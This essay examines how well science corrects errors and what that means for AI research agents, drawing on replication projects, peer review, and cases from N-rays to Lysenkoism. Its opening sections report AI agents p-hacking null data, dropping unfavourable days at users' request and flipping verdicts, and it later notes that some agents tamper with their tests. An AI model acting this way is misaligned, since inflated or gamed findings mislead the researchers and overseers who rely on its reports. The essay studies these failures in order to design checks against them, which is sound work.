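A result's *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong when there is no real effect. Scientists commonly call a result statistically significant if its *p*-value is no more than 5%. Someone who runs twenty independent tests on pure noise, which an AI agent can do in minutes, has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result. Reporting only the significant results is a form of *p*-hacking.

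In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data from a job-support programme that had no effect on anything. They asked for one "compelling, defensible finding", which encouraged a striking answer, but they also asked the agents to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. A test chosen in advance would be significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because looking at the data before choosing what to test is enough to invalidate the *p*-value.

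People can push agents further in this direction. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps company staff compare two versions of a product. Some users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. In a number of sessions the agent complied and recommended removing unfavourable days.

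In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told agents to pick whichever defensible analysis best matched a hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, but Claude Code reversed its verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis, which a reviewer who checked only the estimates would have missed.

### Selecting on replication

Developers could reward an agent only when a separate team confirms its finding with new data. If a careful laboratory (*e* = 75, *W* = 0.8) tested every finding in the table once, about 9.4 of the least careful simulated laboratory's 68 findings would pass, three of them false, compared with 4.1 of the most careful laboratory's 7.8. If each pass earns a point and failures carry no penalty, the least careful laboratory still scores highest. If each failure loses a fifth of a point, the most careful laboratory scores 3.4, the middle one 2.7 and the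 least careful −2.3.

A far harsher penalty failed in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, partly because many findings went untested and partly because the program copied whichever laboratory had been luckiest. A developer can avoid the second problem by running the same agent on thousands of tasks and selecting on its average score, so a lucky streak would matter much less than in a human career.

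Checking takes little work only if the agents are already careful. Testing the most careful laboratory's findings adds an eighth to its number of studies. Testing the least careful laboratory's findings would take a careful laboratory about 109 rounds, which is longer than the findings took to produce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports a similar backlog from groups of agents working on theoretical problems. Within weeks, the agents had produced material that the paper estimates would take months to review. Developers could test a random tenth of the findings, which would leave each agent's expected score per tested finding the same but make the scores noisier.

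Reproduction takes much less work than replication. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly when given the original data and code for 54 social science papers. But a *p*-hacked result also reproduces, so rewarding reproduction would not discourage *p*-hacking.

Testing the agents' analyses on new data would discourage it. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' programs on fresh datasets with no real effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% gave significant results. If nobody can collect more data, they propose rerunning the agent on random parts of the original data to see whether it chooses the same analysis more often when that analysis looks significant. They would then multiply the reported *p*-value by λ, which is how often the agent chooses the analysis when it looks significant divided by how often it chooses it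 overall. In the simulated job-support data, the median λ was 19, which would turn a reported *p*-value of 0.01 into 0.19.

The correction reduced false positives to about 5%, but it needed 640 replays for each analysis. It also missed more real effects. With 240 replays, it detected a modest effect 49.5% of the time, while a test chosen in advance detected it 78.8% of the time.

Selecting agents by whether their findings replicate would also change what they study. An agent can score well by confirming what everybody already expects, and Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that the most rigorous science may be "desperately uninteresting". Developers could give more credit for findings that other agents had thought unlikely, but then agents would gain by exaggerating how surprising their claims were. If the agents that try to replicate a claim are copies of the one that made it, they may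 repeat its mistakes and confirm a false finding.

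## Measured error correction in human science

Developers who reward AI agents for findings that replicate need to know how often human findings replicate. Scientists publish many mistakes and correct only some of them, so the agents should be compared with science's actual error rate rather than a standard of no errors. Several large projects have now measured that rate.

### Replication projects

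In a replication project, researchers try to replicate a batch of published findings. They usually fix the sample size and the analysis beforehand, so that they can't *p*-hack the results toward success or failure.

The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the originals had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the replications did. Camerer and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics, and 11 of the replications (61%) produced a significant result. With so few experiments, the economics figure could easily be twenty points too high or too low.

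The broadest project is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. As part of SCORE, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replication was significant in the same direction for 49.3% of the papers, and significant in the opposite direction for 9.7%. Small samples don't explain the failures, because the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. The choice of papers was only partly random, because the teams tested those of the 1,500 eligible papers that they had the money and expertise to repeat.

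Laboratory biology has done no better. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50. Poor records were part of the problem, as Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, found that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only four of the 193. Among positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers, 43% were significant in the same direction when repeated, compared with about 87% expected if the originals and replications were consistent. The median effect was 85% smaller in the replications. Original findings of no effect held up better, though there were only 15 of them.

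Those experiments came from prominent papers, which may not be typical. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2025) describes the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which sampled ordinary experiments by Brazilian researchers that used common methods, such as a maze test of anxiety in rodents. The initiative assigned each of 60 experiments to three laboratories, without telling them which paper the experiment came from or what the result was. Between 15% and 45% of the findings replicated, depending on the criterion, according to AcademicJobs' *Understanding the Scope of Reproducibility Issues in Brazilian Biomedical Labs*. After releasing their first results, the coordinators found mistakes in their own data and had to revise 18% of the replications.

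### Why the rate depends on the criterion

Suppose a study finds that tutoring raises test scores by 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 6.9. A much larger replication finds a gain of 1.2 points (0.2 to 2.2). Tutoring seems to work, but its effect seems much smaller than the first estimate. If the replication had found 0.8 points (−0.2 to 1.8), it would be unclear whether tutoring works at all.

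The table applies four common criteria to these two invented replications. The last two columns give success rates by the same criteria for the cancer project's positive effects and the SCORE papers.

| Criterion for success | Gain of 1.2 | Gain of 0.8 | Cancer biology | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication is significant in the same direction | yes | no | 43% | 49% |
| Original estimate lies in the replication's interval | no | no | 18% | 29% |
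| Replication estimate lies in the original's interval | yes | no | 43% | 39% |
| Both studies together give a significant result | yes | yes | 62% | 75% |

The last criterion is lenient because it counts the original study as evidence for itself. If chance inflated the original result, the combined result will be inflated too. The second criterion is strict because a large replication has a narrow interval, and an inflated original estimate will usually fall outside it even when the effect is real. It also counts a replication as a failure if its effect is much larger than the original. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and got replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

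The best criterion depends on what the reader wants to know. A school deciding whether tutoring is worth the money needs to know how large the gain is, while a psychologist testing a theory may care only whether there is one. Anyone comparing AI agents with human scientists has to use the same criterion for both, because a replication rate of 60% would be better than SCORE's human baseline by the first criterion and worse by the last.

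### Checking the original data

SCORE researchers also tested whether results could be reproduced from the original data, but they could find the data for only 24% of 600 papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). They tried to reproduce 143 papers and got precisely the published result for 54% and at least roughly the same result for 74%. These figures were 77% and 91% when authors had shared both data and code, and 11% and 38% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census.

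SCORE also asked at least five analysts to examine the data behind each of 100 papers however they thought best. About three-quarters of the analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave nearly the same effect size. A published number therefore depends partly on who did the analysis, even when nobody made a mistake.

### What peer reviewers catch

Peer reviewers can stop errors before publication. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested how many they catch. They disguised three published reports of randomised trials, planted nine major and five minor errors in each, and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*, who knew they were taking part in a study.

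*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay critical of peer review.

These counts probably understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who has found three fatal flaws has little reason to look for a fourth. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from a similar *BMJ* test describes listing three such flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted. Recommendations to the editor avoid this problem but are not very reassuring either. The first paper was bad enough that every reviewer should have recommended rejecting it, but at least 30% did not. In all three papers, reviewers who did not recommend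 rejection found fewer errors, and fewer than 40% of them noticed that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way.

Training peer reviewers improved their error detection slightly, for a time. Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a day's workshop, sent a second group a self-study package, and left a third untrained. On the next paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the self-study group 3.14, and the untrained group 2.13. About six months later the gap had narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for reviewers' earlier scores. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a Cochrane review of ten trials, also concludes that training may make little or no difference to review quality. Its estimate for error detection comes from a single trial of 418 reviewers, apparently the Schroter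 trial, so it adds no independent evidence on that point.

Journals normally use more than one reviewer, which helps if they notice different things. If each reviewer had the same 29% chance of spotting each major error, three working independently would together find about 5.7 of the nine. But some errors are easier to spot than others. If each reviewer had a 60% chance of spotting each of three errors and a 13% chance of spotting each of the other six, the average reviewer would still find 2.58, but three would together find only about 4.9, because they would mostly catch the same easy ones. AI reviewers that share a blind spot would have this problem more severely.

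Reviewers also disagree about what to publish. Smaldino and colleagues cite many studies that found low agreement on grants, conference papers and journal articles. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Authors understandably find this unfair, but some disagreement is useful, because a second reviewer who always agreed with the first would never catch anything the first had missed.

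Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that peer review is meant to be a second check, after authors have checked their own work. If AI agents submit papers that nobody has checked, the first check will come from reviewers, who miss most major errors.

### Retractions and later citations

Journals can retract a paper, but they rarely do. The journalist Richard Van Noorden reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the share of papers later retracted had risen above 0.2%. The share that fails to replicate is far larger, partly because journals retract papers for misconduct or serious error, and an honest study can fail to replicate by chance. Retraction is also slow. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) found that it came an average of 33 months after publication, by which time other researchers may have built on the paper.

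Many scientists miss or ignore corrections to the work they cite. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 5.4% mentioned the retraction. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) found that only 12% of citations made after a finding failed to replicate acknowledged the failure. These figures don't measure how many citing papers reached a wrong conclusion as a result, since an author may mention a retracted study in a list of ten and rely on the other nine.

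### Replication by close colleagues

Even a successful replication can be misleading. Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that the scientists best able to confirm a result are often those whose confirmation provides the least evidence for it. To repeat a difficult experiment, a scientist needs to understand the methods and have some reason to trust the people who devised them. She usually gets both by training in the same field, borrowing materials or working with the original team. But she may also pick up their mistaken assumptions, so her success may show only that she has closely copied how their laboratory works.

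Duede and Evans mention a type of laser that, as of 1975, nobody had built without help from someone who had built one before. A laser either works or doesn't, so this reliance on help doesn't matter there, but it matters for a general claim about nature because the result may depend on some peculiarity of the equipment that every laboratory has copied. They therefore value conceptual replication, in which different people test the same idea with different methods and data.

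Replications can be much weaker evidence when they are not independent. Suppose half of a field's new findings are true, and an independent replication succeeds 90% of the time for a true finding and 5% of the time for a false one. One success raises the probability that the finding is true from 50% to 95%, and a second raises it to 99.7%. Now suppose the replicators are close colleagues, and 30% of false findings come from a flaw in a method they share, so these findings always replicate. One success then raises the probability to only 73%, and it stays there after a second.

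The 30% is invented. Duede and Evans argue their case without measuring how common shared flaws are, but they cite a test of part of the argument. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) compared published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of a large programme of automated experiments. Claims from centralised communities, whose papers shared many authors and methods, were less likely to agree with the experiments.

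### Two readings of the record

On a pessimistic reading of this evidence, science corrects itself poorly. About half of published findings fail to replicate, reviewers miss most planted errors, and authors keep citing refuted work. Some errors reach patients. Errington and colleagues report that the ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs that had seemed to slow a fatal nerve disease in mice, and found that none worked. Eight of them had already failed in clinical trials that cost millions of dollars and involved thousands of patients.

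On a more hopeful reading, a single paper is only a first report, and scientists rely on results that have survived years of testing. Tyner and colleagues lean this way, writing that whether any one study replicates matters little in the long run because evidence accumulates. They add that nobody knows the best replication rate, since a field that takes risks on unlikely ideas will produce many false leads and an occasional big discovery. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) compares early cancer research to a diagnostic test that picks treatments for clinical trials. Judging such a test requires knowing both how many good treatments it rejects and how many bad ones it lets through, and replication projects mostly measure the bad ones let through.

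Two findings support the hopeful reading. First, scientists can often tell which published claims are weak. In SCORE, two methods of pooling people's forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time about whether a claim would replicate, though none of the three automated methods tested was consistently effective. Second, claims repeated in several papers were more reliable than claims from a single paper, though still far from certain. In Danchev and colleagues' data, single-paper claims agreed with the automated experiments 19% more often than chance, while claims from several papers did so 45.5% more often than chance.

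The long neglect of bacteria in ulcer research shows that a claim's age and popularity are poor substitutes for testing it. To find out which reading is right, researchers could draw a random sample of claims from textbooks and medical guidelines, count how many independent groups had tested each one, and then try to replicate the claims by the criteria SCORE used for single papers. If claims tested by many groups replicated 90% of the time, the hopeful reading would be right about the knowledge people actually use. If they replicated only slightly more often than claims from single papers, the pessimistic reading would be right.

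Researchers could also follow refuted findings for a decade or two to see whether they disappear from textbooks and later experiments. Scientists sometimes drop an idea without announcing it, so this would detect corrections that retraction counts miss. It would also show how long correction takes. If human science needs ten years to sort good findings from bad, a collective of AI researchers that produced ten years' worth of papers in a month would have many unsorted claims, and its agents would already be building on them.

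## Experimental feedback compared with social norms

Step 3 of the argument is that science is reliable partly because of its norms and partly because of regular contact with experiment. The two are hard to separate, because scientists need rules for running and reporting experiments, and many of those rules would be pointless without experiments. But it matters which contributes more, because developers can give AI agents rules much more easily than they can give them laboratories.

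### What settles a scientific dispute

Karl Popper treated experiment as the main check on theories. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that no number of observations can prove a general theory, but that a single one can refute it. "All swans are white" is scientific because a black swan would refute it. But Popper thought refutation also requires scientists to agree on what they observed, in this case that the black bird was a swan. He later wrote that science owes its objectivity to public criticism, since individual scientists are rarely impartial.

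In *The Iron Rule of Explanation*, a chapter of his 2020 book *The Knowledge Machine*, Strevens argues that science depends above all on one norm, the iron rule, which says that scientists must try to settle all their arguments by empirical testing. To test two hypotheses against each other, they need an experiment or measurement with a possible outcome that one hypothesis, together with its supporting assumptions, can explain and the other can't.

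Scientists can follow the rule and still draw different conclusions from the same result. Strevens imagines two nineteenth-century physicists, one who thinks heat is a fluid and one who thinks it is the motion of small particles. They disagree about how heat crosses empty space, so they put a pane of glass in its way. If the glass doesn't slow the heat, the first physicist can say that the fluid passes through tiny holes in the glass. If it does, the second can say that glass blocks heat rays although it lets light through. Neither has to give in, but they can agree on what to try next, such as more panes or other materials.

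Strevens thinks the iron rule works because it lets ambitious people win only by collecting data. Andrew Schally, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on brain hormones, estimated that he processed tissue from 160,000 pigs to get less than a thousandth of a gram of one hormone. The iron rule is itself a social norm, and it is valuable because it makes people do experiments. The rule can't be the only route to reliable knowledge, though, since mathematicians settle their arguments by proof.

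The historian Naomi Oreskes puts more weight on criticism. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), she argues that scientists have no single method that guarantees truth, and that people should trust a consensus when experts have reached it by criticising one another's claims. Like Longino, she thinks this works best in a diverse community. One of her examples is Edward Clarke, a Harvard physician who claimed in 1873 that higher education damaged women's reproductive health. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women doctors of the time, answered him with data she had collected from women. Male doctors could have collected the same data, but few had much reason to doubt Clarke.

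### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that experiments can settle a dispute by themselves. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) explains that experimenting takes skill, including knowledge that people can't put into words. When a second laboratory repeats a difficult experiment and gets a different result, either the first result was wrong or the second laboratory did the experiment badly. The only reliable way to tell whether a laboratory did the experiment well is to check whether it got the right result, but the right result is what the two laboratories disagree about. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress.

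The regress is easy to escape if everybody agrees on what a working apparatus does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, co-written by the philosopher Allan Franklin, quotes Collins on a laser that physicists found hard to copy. A working one could vaporise concrete, so nobody argued about which lasers worked. The regress is a more serious problem when physicists look for something that nobody has detected before.

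### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a well-known physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays. Within a year, at least 30 papers had confirmed them, according to Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* Blondlot detected the rays by watching in a dark room for a spark or a line of phosphorescent paint to brighten slightly. Many physicists outside France saw no brightening. According to The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell*, some of them met at a British scientific conference and chose Robert Wood, an American expert in optics, to visit Nancy in September 1904.

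Wood couldn't see the spark brighten, and his hosts told him his eyes weren't sensitive enough. He asked them to say when his hand was blocking the rays. They never got it right, and they reported changes while he was holding his hand still. They showed him a prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. Wood secretly removed it in the dark, and they went on finding the rays in the same places. He also swapped a steel file, supposedly a source of N-rays, for a piece of wood of the same shape, and the observer still reported the file's effect.

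Blondlot's laboratory also had photographs, but these could be biased despite seeming more objective. The photographer moved the plate by hand every five seconds, between exposures with the rays and exposures without them, and knew which was which. If he lingered slightly on one side, that image would come out brighter. Wood proposed a blind test using two screens that looked identical, one of which should block the rays. One person would choose between the screens, and another would take a dozen or more photographs without knowing which screen was in place.

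The apparatus could not settle the question as long as the observer knew what he was supposed to see. Wood's remedy was a rule restricting what the observer could know, and he could apply it only because Blondlot let a sceptic into the laboratory. The 30 confirming papers had been weak evidence because they used the same method and most of the researchers hoped the French discovery was real. According to a history that Hines cites, the French Academy of Sciences received only one more confirmation in the years after Wood described his visit in *Nature*.

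### Weber's gravitational waves

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that violent events in space send out waves that very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect these waves with heavy aluminium bars. He placed two bars far apart and counted how often both were disturbed at once, since a passing lorry would affect only one. In 1969 he reported that this happened more often than chance would produce. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010) reports that his rate was about 1,000 times what the theory implied, and that six other experiments found nothing.

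Weber answered at least one of these failures. In *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, a 1974 exchange of letters in Physics Today, he argued that his critic Richard Garwin of IBM had used one of the least sensitive bars in operation, because it was only a tenth as heavy as Weber's smallest working bar. Collins's argument predicts this kind of reply.

The critics, who had seen no signal, therefore checked whether they could have missed one. They exchanged data and programs, and reanalysed their data with Weber's preferred method. They also put pulses of known energy into their detectors and confirmed that they could detect the pulses. Weber's method failed to pick up such pulses, whoever used it.

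They found mistakes in his analysis as well. David Douglass, who had his own detector at the University of Rochester, found a programming error that had produced nearly all the coincidences on one four-day tape. Weber had also reported an excess of coincidences between his detector and Douglass's, but one clock was set to Eastern Daylight Time and the other to Greenwich Mean Time, so the supposedly simultaneous events were four hours apart. Weber replied that his conclusions had never rested on computer analysis alone, and that two other laboratories had made larger errors with one of his tapes.

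Garwin's colleague James Levine showed that an analyst's choice of thresholds could make noise look like a signal. He generated two streams of random numbers and cut them into 40 segments. For each segment, he tried three detection thresholds per stream and kept whichever of the nine combinations gave the most coincidences. This selection added 258 coincidences to the roughly 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of six standard deviations. Weber denied adjusting his thresholds in this way. In 1976 he published results for a range of thresholds, but by then physicists had made up their minds and nobody tried to answer him.

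Franklin thinks the critics' evidence was much better. Collins accepts that the critics behaved rationally, but he doesn't think the evidence forced their conclusion. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, describes most of the negative results as ambivalent, because each group could have blamed its own lack of skill. Then Garwin published a blunt rejection of Weber's claim, and others followed. Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, adds that Weber could have refused to accept the calibration pulses, arguing that an electrical pulse might not affect a bar the way a gravitational wave would.

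Franklin seems right that Weber's claim was no longer credible by 1975, since Weber's method missed calibration pulses that were definitely there. But Collins is right that the pulses counted as evidence only because both sides accepted them as a fair substitute for gravitational waves. Franklin considers the case unusual, because in most experiments nobody disputes the calibration.

### LIGO's blind injections

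LIGO, a pair of detectors in Washington state and Louisiana, continued the search with lasers. Each detector has arms 4 kilometres long and can register a change in their length of about a ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter. Noise at that scale often looks like a signal, so the project tested its analysts. A few people secretly inserted fake signals, called blind injections, and everyone else analysed the data without knowing whether a candidate was real. In September 2010 the physicists saw a promising signal and nicknamed it Big Dog. By March 2011 they had a paper announcing a discovery ready to submit, and only then learned that the signal was one of the fakes.

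Collins followed the physicists' analysis of two planted signals, Big Dog and an earlier one. He found that even when the signal was strong, they had to agree on assumptions that no calculation could prove. Still, the exercise tested their whole procedure, including their own judgement, against a known answer, a check Weber never had.

On 14 September 2015 both detectors recorded a signal within a hundredth of a second of each other. Collins had seen about half a dozen earlier claims fail and at first took it for another false alarm, but by the third day he thought it was real. The physicists spent five months checking the signal, including whether anybody had injected it, before announcing the discovery. In 2017 LIGO recorded two neutron stars merging. A space telescope detected a burst of gamma rays less than two seconds later, and astronomers then found the merger's fading glow. Like the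 vaporised concrete, the glow was a sign that people could recognise without first agreeing on whether the detectors worked.

### The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

OPERA, an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, timed neutrinos that the CERN laboratory near Geneva had sent through 730 kilometres of rock. In September 2011 the team reported that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. The gap was about six times the estimated error. The team had already spent months looking for a mistake, and it asked other physicists to help find one.

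Most physicists expected a mistake, partly because of a supernova seen in 1987. Its neutrinos had reached Earth a few hours before its light, and at the speed OPERA reported they would have arrived about four years before it. The comparison wasn't conclusive, because the supernova's neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's.

CERN then sent shorter pulses, which made each neutrino's departure time more certain. Twenty more neutrinos arrived early by about the same amount. This ruled out one possible error, but the test couldn't reveal a timing fault because the team was still using the same clocks. Early in 2012 the team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable that had delayed a timing signal by about 70 billionths of a second, and a clock running slightly fast that had hidden part of the delay. By June three other detectors at Gran Sasso had timed neutrinos from the same source and found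 that they travelled no faster than light.

The dispute over Weber's claim lasted about six years, and the neutrino dispute lasted about nine months. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to doubt both claims, but CERN could send more neutrinos when they were needed, whereas nobody could produce detectable gravitational waves.

### Where norms matter most

Scientists need hardly any rules to agree on an unmistakable result, such as a working laser. The signals reported for N-rays and in Weber's gravitational-wave experiments were faint enough for people to find what they hoped for, and critics needed blinding, shared programs and calibration to prevent this. Norms may therefore matter most where experimental feedback is slow, expensive or ambiguous.

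Differences between fields fit this only partly. In 2010 Fanelli found that about 70% of hypothesis-testing papers in space science reported support for their hypothesis, compared with about 92% in psychology and psychiatry. We would expect this if ambiguous data leave researchers more room to confirm their ideas, though psychologists may also choose safer hypotheses. Psychology's low replication rates are also consistent with ambiguous data having this effect. But many psychology experiments take an hour, and many experiments on cancer cells take only weeks, so slow feedback can't be the main problem in either field.

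Particle physics has some of the slowest and most expensive experiments in science, yet its major results have a good record, and its rules are unusually strict. Physicists normally claim a discovery only if chance would produce such a strong signal less than once in about 3.5 million tries, and they often hide the crucial data from themselves until they have settled how to analyze it. Two rival teams with separate detectors searched for the Higgs boson at CERN. Strevens notes that some of the physicists hoped to confirm the standard theory and others to overturn it, but all agreed that the experiment was worth doing. Physicists also have very precise theories to test, so the rules may explain only part of this record. Ambiguous feedback seems to be a greater danger than slow feedback, and good rules can reduce the ambiguity.

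### How far experiments limit AI

A program can pass or fail its tests in seconds, and a proof assistant can check many proofs almost as quickly. Clinical trials and studies of how forests recover from drought often take years. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that even his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to wait for such results, partly because scientists often can't design one experiment until they have finished another. He also thinks superintelligence would help today's particle physicists little, because they lack the data to choose between their theories, although it might help them build a bigger accelerator sooner.

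The limit is easy to calculate. If a project spends a fraction *w* of its time waiting for experiments, and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

times faster. With *s* = 100, a software project that spends 1% of its time waiting would go about 50 times faster. A cell biology project that spends half its time waiting would go only about twice as fast, and a clinical trial that spends 95% of its time waiting would gain about 5%.

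Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, because AI agents could run many experiments in parallel and invent better instruments. He notes that scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a gene-editing tool. He blames much of the length of clinical trials on drugs that barely work and therefore need huge studies, so more effective drugs might shorten trials. But he is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year, because too many experiments would have to succeed the first time.

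Fast agents could reanalyse the old data thousands of times while they waited for new data. Levine needed only nine combinations of thresholds per segment to get an impressive signal from noise. A collective working on slow questions would therefore need strict rules, such as fixing the analysis before the data arrive. Some of these rules are easier to enforce on software than on people. A developer can withhold the labels that show which patients received a drug, or plant false signals in the data as LIGO did, provided the agents can't look up the answers.

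Quick feedback also has to measure the right thing. Some agents tamper with their tests, and people then can't use the immediate results to judge whether the agents' programs work.

### Laboratories run by AI

AI can now make predictions much faster than anyone can test them. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its software had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* (Thais, Trotta and colleagues, 2026) cites materials scientists who found that the predictions did not meet basic standards of novelty and usefulness.

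An AI system that runs real experiments can still misinterpret the results, and it may take another group to find the error. Also in 2023, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software planned the recipes and interpreted the X-ray measurements. Outside chemists reanalysed the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials and that the software had mistaken known compounds for new ones.

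More recent systems have done well on questions with a clear measurement. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the model GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory to make a protein more cheaply. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40%. Both companies had a commercial interest in the result, and they tested only one protein. But cost per gram is hard to misread, and each round gave the model many results to learn from.

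Experimental feedback comes much more slowly in medicine. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that Robin, its system of AI agents, had proposed an existing glaucoma drug, ripasudil, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. People carried out the laboratory work, and Robin analysed the results and suggested what to test next. The drug made retinal cells better at clearing away debris, and the whole project took less than three months. Finding out whether the drug preserves sight would require a clinical trial, in which researchers would have to wait for the disease to progress at its usual rate, even though an AI system had chosen the drug.

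## Soviet genetics under a single authority

Soviet geneticists gradually lost the freedom that other physicists had to test Blondlot's N-rays and Weber's gravitational waves and publish what they found. From the early 1930s, officials backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who came to deny that genes exist, and in 1948 the Communist Party made his doctrine compulsory. Soviet genetics had been among the best in the world, with its own institutes and close foreign contacts, so the case shows that even a strong field can lose its safeguards when a single authority controls them all.

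### Vernalisation without proper trials

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a spell of cold before it will flower, but hard frosts can kill the young plants. Lysenko proposed chilling the moistened seed and sowing it in spring, a technique called vernalisation. He claimed that this would greatly increase yields, but *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied how chilling affects flowering and had seen no increase in yields. Lysenko also believed that the treated plants would pass the change on to their offspring, which geneticists already knew to be false.

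According to Memorial University's *Science & Politics in the Soviet Union*, Lysenko claimed a 15% gain in yield without running controlled experiments. A controlled trial would have compared treated and untreated seed on many neighbouring plots, because yields can easily differ by more than 15% between a wet year and a dry one. Lysenko rejected statistics and saw no need for controls. Some of his experiments used only two plants, and if one died he left it out of the results.

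Controlled trials were the first safeguard to fail. In November 1929 four leading plant scientists called vernalisation promising in a farming newspaper and advised thorough testing before farms adopted it, but in 1931 the government ordered farms to use it. By 1935 it was clear that the technique took far too much work and could stop seeds from germinating. The biologist Valery Soyfer (2001) writes that Lysenko began to falsify his results once the method failed to raise yields, and that Communist leaders still thought highly of him.

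### Journals, posts and arrests

Lysenko acquired his own journal in 1932, according to *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017). He could then publish without first persuading other specialists. He and the philosopher Isaak Prezent expanded vernalisation into a theory of heredity, according to which breeders could "retrain" plants by changing their surroundings. They named it Michurinist biology after Ivan Michurin, a popular fruit breeder whose main ideas had little to do with Lysenko's.

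Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant scientist, helped Lysenko at first. Vavilov had collected seeds from about 50 countries, and he saw vernalisation as a way to make plants from different regions flower at the same time so he could cross them. But Lysenko promised a new crop variety in two or three years, while geneticists said they needed four or five.

Lysenko then prevailed through the government's control of appointments rather than through his evidence. The government removed Vavilov as president of the agricultural academy in 1935 and gave Lysenko the post in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938 the authorities shot 12 of the academy's 52 members on false charges. In 1939 Lysenko and Prezent complained to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov the following year, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.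 Lysenko took over Vavilov's genetics institute. A former student who had changed sides took over Vavilov's plant institute and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers.

### The August 1948 session

Geneticists could still teach, and after the war they criticised Lysenko more openly. In 1945 leaders of the Academy of Sciences, the country's main scientific body, objected to his election to its presidium because of his poor scientific reputation. Biologists at Moscow State University attacked his views at conferences in 1947 and 1948.

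Meanwhile, contact with foreign colleagues was becoming dangerous. *President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov, 1996) describes how officials in 1947 accused two medical researchers, Nina Kliueva and Grigory Roskin, of trading state secrets. The two had tried to publish a book in the United States. Geneticists had many friends in the West, which left them open to similar suspicion. That October Lysenko wrote to Stalin that Western genetics served eugenics and racism, and asked for help against his critics. He was also promising Stalin a new wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual harvest. Stalin replied within days that Michurin's approach was the only scientific one.

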